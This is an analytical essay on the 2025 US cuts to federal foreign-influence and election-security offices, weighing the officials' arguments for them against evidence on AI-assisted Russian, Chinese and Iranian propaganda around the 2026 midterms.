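At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told senators that "CISA's gotten far off-mission" and was using resources in ways no one had intended, Defense One (2025) reported. She wanted a "smaller, more nimble" agency and promised to keep the department out of work on misinformation, according to CyberScoop's *Noem*.

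The history in the Senate Commerce Committee report gives her some support. Both chambers unanimously passed the 2018 law creating CISA, as a bill about cybersecurity and infrastructure. The department's budget request for 2019 included no disinformation work for the office that became CISA. Three years after the law passed, CISA director Jen Easterly argued that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", a definition broad enough to cover almost any false belief. But this expansion began under Trump, when the department set up a team on foreign influence in March 2018.

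Warner's defense of CISA is strongest on the protection of election offices, the mission Noem wanted the agency to return to. Her argument would justify dropping the work on false claims, but CISA halted all of its election security work, much of which had nothing to do with what people posted. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, told the AP that federal officials had warned his office in 2023 about a suspicious envelope, early enough to intercept it. In 2024 they told him about an emailed bomb threat before he knew of it.

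### Redundancy

ODNI called FMIC redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans. Gabbard argued more broadly that her own office had more than doubled in size and was "getting in the way of the mission" of bringing intelligence together. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Congress had meant ODNI to be a lean organization with small staffs. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, praised Gabbard for going after "redundancies, inefficiencies, politicization, and weaponization". ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) collects these statements.

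This is the most conventional of the arguments, and Warner partly accepts it. He said there was "broad, bipartisan agreement" that ODNI needed reform, and noted that Congress was already requiring Gabbard to submit a plan. He did not concede that FMIC in particular duplicated anyone's work.

The best reply is that monitoring was only part of FMIC's job. Even if several agencies watch the same Russian network, someone has to combine what they know and start the process that leads to a public warning. Crawford told CNN he was confident that the intelligence agencies would continue to "assess and warn policymakers" about foreign influence, which is different from warning voters. The redundancy argument therefore supports a merger if the offices that inherit the center's functions also take on the warnings.

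It is also hard to reconcile with the censorship argument, which ODNI made in the next bullet point of its fact sheet. If FMIC's core functions were a cover for censorship, moving them to another office would not stop it. ODNI could answer that it wanted to keep the intelligence analysis and end its dealings with social media companies, but that would only justify limiting contact with those companies.

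The FBI says its Counterintelligence Division and field offices still investigate foreign influence. They may well be able to, but Bondi's limits on criminal charges leave them fewer ways to bring a case to court. The claim that an office is redundant also gets weaker as other offices close. By the time Gabbard called FMIC redundant, the other three operations had already closed or stopped their work on foreign influence.

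### Could the offices have been smaller?

More than a dozen current and former officials told CNN they worried the administration had taken "a hatchet, rather than a scalpel" to these programs. They thought it could have downsized the programs and still cut bureaucracy. DiResta and Jurecic, who oppose the closures, admit that officials sometimes misidentified foreign operations and that people exaggerated the threat. They suggest more transparency, required by law if necessary. DiResta is not neutral, because she worked at the Stanford research center that helped run one of the outside projects in Cruz's report, and this makes her concessions more credible.

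Supporters of closure reply that limits had already failed. Mast's committee argues that after Congress let the GEC expire, the State Department reorganized it as R/FIMI and continued its work. Cruz's staff similarly argue that CISA stopped forwarding posts itself only after helping outside groups take over. If agencies respond to limits this way, closing an office looks safer than limiting it, especially to someone worried about what the next Democratic president might do with it.

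That reasoning is most persuasive for the State Department office, which Congress had already ended once. It is less persuasive for the FITF, because lawsuits had already put more distance between its staff and technology companies while the office stayed open.

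## What the evidence shows about AI influence campaigns and weakened defenses

Warner's argument depends on two disputed claims, that AI makes foreign influence campaigns more dangerous and that the 2025 cuts left the country less able to deal with them. "More dangerous" could mean that foreign governments produce more propaganda, that more people see it, or that it changes more votes. The evidence is fairly good on how much propaganda they produce and patchy on how many people see it, and there is little evidence on whether it changes votes.

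### What foreign governments are preparing

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published findings based on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that develops AI tools to analyze and shape online opinion. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American figures. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological profiles.

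If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence of intent, because assembling thousands of files on American public figures takes deliberate effort. They don't show that anyone used the profiles against Americans, or that doing so would have worked. The same file on a senator could help with a propaganda campaign, lobbying or ordinary espionage.

There is better evidence that governments already use commercial AI models for this work. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that American adversaries had planned large propaganda campaigns abroad with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Officials and researchers worried that the same people would target the midterms, but it wasn't clear in mid-October that they had. Warner told Drozdiak that the tools help foreign operatives plan, choose audiences and work out what is effective,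 and called this "a significant evolution in the threat". This claim is broader than his 2024 warnings about realistic fakes, and harder for outsiders to check.

Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports by technology companies and independent monitors. These reports offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics, according to the introduction to *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026). An AI company can catch people who misuse its service, but it can't see what an intelligence agency does with a downloaded model on the agency's own computers.

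Administration officials also told Congress in September 2026 that a wider variety of actors was running influence campaigns because AI tools had spread, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). They mentioned Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, and other foreign groups with fewer resources. Their assessment supports Warner on the threat, even though it comes from the administration that made the cuts. But the number of groups running campaigns doesn't measure how many Americans any of them reached.

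### More propaganda, at about the same quality

The operators of DCWeekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, began using an OpenAI model to write articles in September 2023. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University compared the site before and after the switch. After it, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

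So AI let the operators expand without losing quality, which supports the claim that it makes campaigns cheaper, but it did not make individual articles noticeably more convincing. The study covers early tools and written articles, not the videos that dominated the 2026 campaign.

### How a fake video found an audience

In October 2026 Storm-1516, the Russian network behind the Bucks County video, targeted a Democratic Senate candidate. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how two of its videos spread. A month-old X account with few followers posted them on Tuesday, October 20. A network of 15 accounts that Clemson's Darren Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. Researchers had seen all three spread Storm-1516's stories before, and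 one had advertised for paid partnerships.

One video got about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts.

AI probably helped make the videos, since Linvill said the network typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. But the audience came largely from the three big accounts, and the network was already using influencers in 2024. Making videos more cheaply is of limited use if a campaign still has to find someone with followers to share them. The 857,000 figure doesn't show how many viewers were American voters, how many watched for more than a moment, or how many believed what they saw.

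Some fakes did not require advanced technology. A week later, the Associated Press covered videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas, in a story MPR News ran as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, thought AI had likely generated the Talarico video but called the Brown one a "fairly low-tech fake". The Brown video used the name and picture of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". It harmed her whether or not it changed anyone's vote. X took down the original posts, but copies remained, some with hundreds of shares.

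### Can AI change votes?

Hause Lin and colleagues showed in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) that AI can shift political opinions in conversation. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than researchers usually measure from political advertisements. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

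Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran larger tests in Britain, with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they found that training a model specifically to persuade could raise its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions could raise it by up to 27 percent. These methods also made the models less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less, so detailed profiles like GoLaxy's may be less useful for persuading people than they sound.

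These are strong experiments on persuasion, but they don't test Storm-1516's methods. Participants agreed to discuss politics and paid attention to the replies, whereas someone scrolling through a feed hasn't agreed to watch a fake newscast and can skip it after two seconds. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale also doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of voters switched candidates. A foreign government that could get millions of Americans into long conversations with a chatbot would be a much more serious threat, but the midterm campaigns that researchers described relied mainly on posts and videos.

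Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest skeptical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that mass persuasion is difficult because voters have existing loyalties and hear from many other sources, and that attention is scarcer than content. Misleading material was plentiful before generative AI, so producing more of it doesn't necessarily mean people consume more of it. The experiments published later that year weaken the view that AI can't persuade, but they don't test whether AI content can attract attention, because researchers supplied the audience.

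Linvill partly agrees with the skeptics. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, though propaganda can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thought the last posts before a vote were meant to affect turnout by stirring anger or fear. An experiment that measures only which candidate people prefer could miss an effect on turnout.

Nobody has shown that a foreign influence campaign changed the result of an American election. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, James Lindsay explains that this would be very difficult to prove or disprove because too many other things affect how people vote. He notes that government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common the campaigns are and how they work. There is good evidence that AI makes influence campaigns easier to run,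 but not that it makes them more likely to decide elections.

### From weekly warnings to none planned

The clearest change since the cuts is that officials tell the public less about foreign threats. In 2024 ODNI and other agencies issued statements about foreign threats to the election, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026 officials said they would write two more classified reports before the midterms but release no further declassified information or warnings, according to Matishak. ODNI had kept the procedure for notifying the public but evidently didn't expect to use it.

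Part of the difference may be that foreign campaigns have been less intense around midterms than around presidential elections. That would explain issuing fewer warnings, but not planning to issue none while Russia was running an active campaign.

The October videos show the practical effect. In 2024, three federal agencies publicly attributed the Bucks County video to Russia the day after it appeared. In 2026, Linvill and several research groups attributed the first Senate videos to the same network within days. CISA did not respond when the AP asked about the later videos. Outside researchers can match an operation's style and trace its accounts, but they don't have intercepted messages or informants.

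Voters did hear something about the intelligence from Warner and Himes. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites them on a Russian campaign to discredit congressional candidates. This was better than hearing nothing, but two Democrats saying that Russia is working against Democrats will not persuade many Republicans, particularly when the underlying assessment is secret. Warner and Himes also said that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine.

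In a televised address in July, Trump warned that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he presented no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election or miscounted ballots, and the Chinese actions he cited involved the legal acquisition of voter rolls. US intelligence agencies had not found the danger to the voting system that he described. They had found propaganda, but officials planned no warnings about it.

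### What election offices received

Two days before the midterms, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. The report, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), drew on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. CNN found that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that the cuts had impaired their ability to share what they learned. States and technology companies had the same complaint in mid-October, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026).

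A break-in at an Arizona election website shows how quickly trust in CISA had deteriorated. In June 2025, shortly after American strikes on Iran, someone broke into the state's online portal for candidates and replaced their photographs with an image of Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, said afterward that he had lost confidence in CISA, which he considered weakened and politicized. CISA has rejected such descriptions of its work, and wrote in its plan for the midterms that the Department of Homeland Security had "consistently supported" its security services for election officials.

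The defacement is weak evidence against the cuts, because CISA could not have prevented every break-in even at full strength. It was also not an attack on vote counting. The loss of confidence in CISA matters more, because sharing threat information between states depends on victims reporting attacks, and an official who distrusts CISA has less reason to report them.

In the AP story *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan* (ABC News, 2026), secretaries of state from several other states said CISA no longer offered live exercises or penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to spend roughly $250,000 on private testing instead. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, called communication with CISA "sporadic and irregular" and wanted the agency to bring back intelligence briefings on foreign adversaries.

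CISA published its 13-page election security plan on September 24, more than a month after Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised it. The agency warned about software flaws, hacks of voter databases, insiders and bomb threats, and listed the help it could offer. It did not mention any specific 2026 threat from Russia, China or Iran.

The officials the AP named as critics of CISA were Democrats. The Republican it quoted, West Virginia Secretary of State Kris Warner, had a better experience. He said CISA had continued some of its help throughout Trump's term, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. He acknowledged that the agency had cut back, but his office had hired a departing CISA election security adviser, who helped fill the gaps. West Virginia may have lost little, partly because of that hire.

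Minnesota's experience is similar. States can buy tests and hire experts, so the cuts do not necessarily leave every election office exposed. But the cuts shift the cost to states, and small counties are less likely to be able to pay. States also cannot buy the classified intelligence that Bellows wanted.

### The briefings in Congress

The record in Congress is better for the administration. A report on foreign threats to the midterms was due in May, 180 days before the vote, but reached Congress only around September. In June, Warner, Alex Padilla and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, complained of insufficient coordination with Congress and election officials (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations*, 2026).

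Officials from the National Security Agency, the FBI, ODNI and CISA still briefed House Intelligence Committee members and Senate Intelligence Committee staff in mid-September. Himes got a promise of real-time updates through Election Day. Congress received another classified assessment in October, and Rick Crawford, the House committee's Republican chairman, arranged another briefing for the following week. By then, Warner and Himes said they had better access under Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor.

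Analysts were still identifying which countries were active and whom they opposed a year after Warner and Padilla worried in September 2025 that Gabbard might have ordered an end to such reporting. The October assessment covered Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to Matishak. This continued reporting undercuts the senators' fear and gives some support to ODNI's argument that other offices could take over FMIC's analysis.

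The briefing doesn't show that the analysis was as good as before. A team that has lost staff might catch the largest Russian network but miss a smaller campaign in a single House race, and the lawmakers being briefed would have no way to know. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that the government has lost expertise in information warfare. That is plausible, but the public evidence of damage to warnings and help to states is much stronger than the evidence of damage to intelligence collection.

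The intelligence findings are also reassuring about the vote itself. In a classified assessment completed in 2025, the agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, though Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. Before the midterms, congressional sources told Matishak that foreign powers were still probing electoral systems but did not appear to be trying to tamper with them. In October Himes said he had seen no sign of "either the capability or the intent" to interfere. This evidence does not rule out that the propaganda had an effect.

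### The quiet election

Election Day, November 3, went better than many people had feared. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) described a mostly routine day. An election security center reported limited threats, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. The federal confrontation that election officials had prepared for didn't happen. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026) reported that Republicans lost decisively and that the margins may have helped keep the peace.

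The calm election day is some evidence that the cuts didn't lead to successful interference, since an attack that succeeded against voter rolls or polling places would probably have caused visible trouble. But the states had also spent their own money on defenses, and no country appeared to be attempting such an attack, so the calm doesn't show that the lost defenses were useless.

A calm Election Day is much weaker evidence about influence campaigns, because successful propaganda doesn't cause long lines or broken machines, and most of it appears before the polls open. The Republican defeat also doesn't prove that Russia's campaign against Democrats failed, because Democrats might have won by more without it.

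The government's silence has also become harder to interpret. In 2024, agencies issued frequent warnings, so a week without one was a modest reason to think they had found nothing urgent. In 2026, officials had planned to issue no warnings regardless of what they found, so the public could expect to hear nothing whether a week brought no new influence campaigns or several. Because offices that looked for these campaigns have closed, silence could also mean that nobody in government noticed them. For the same reason, critics can't treat the silence as proof of hidden damage.

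A published intelligence assessment would help, but it may take a long time. The declassified assessment of the 2022 midterms is dated December 2023, more than a year after the vote. The one on 2024 was supposed to come out in 2025 and was still secret in late September 2026. Even a full account of 2026 would include only what the remaining analysts detected. Outside researchers could check part of it by comparing the campaigns they found with those on the government's list, and by asking county officials when, if ever, someone warned them.
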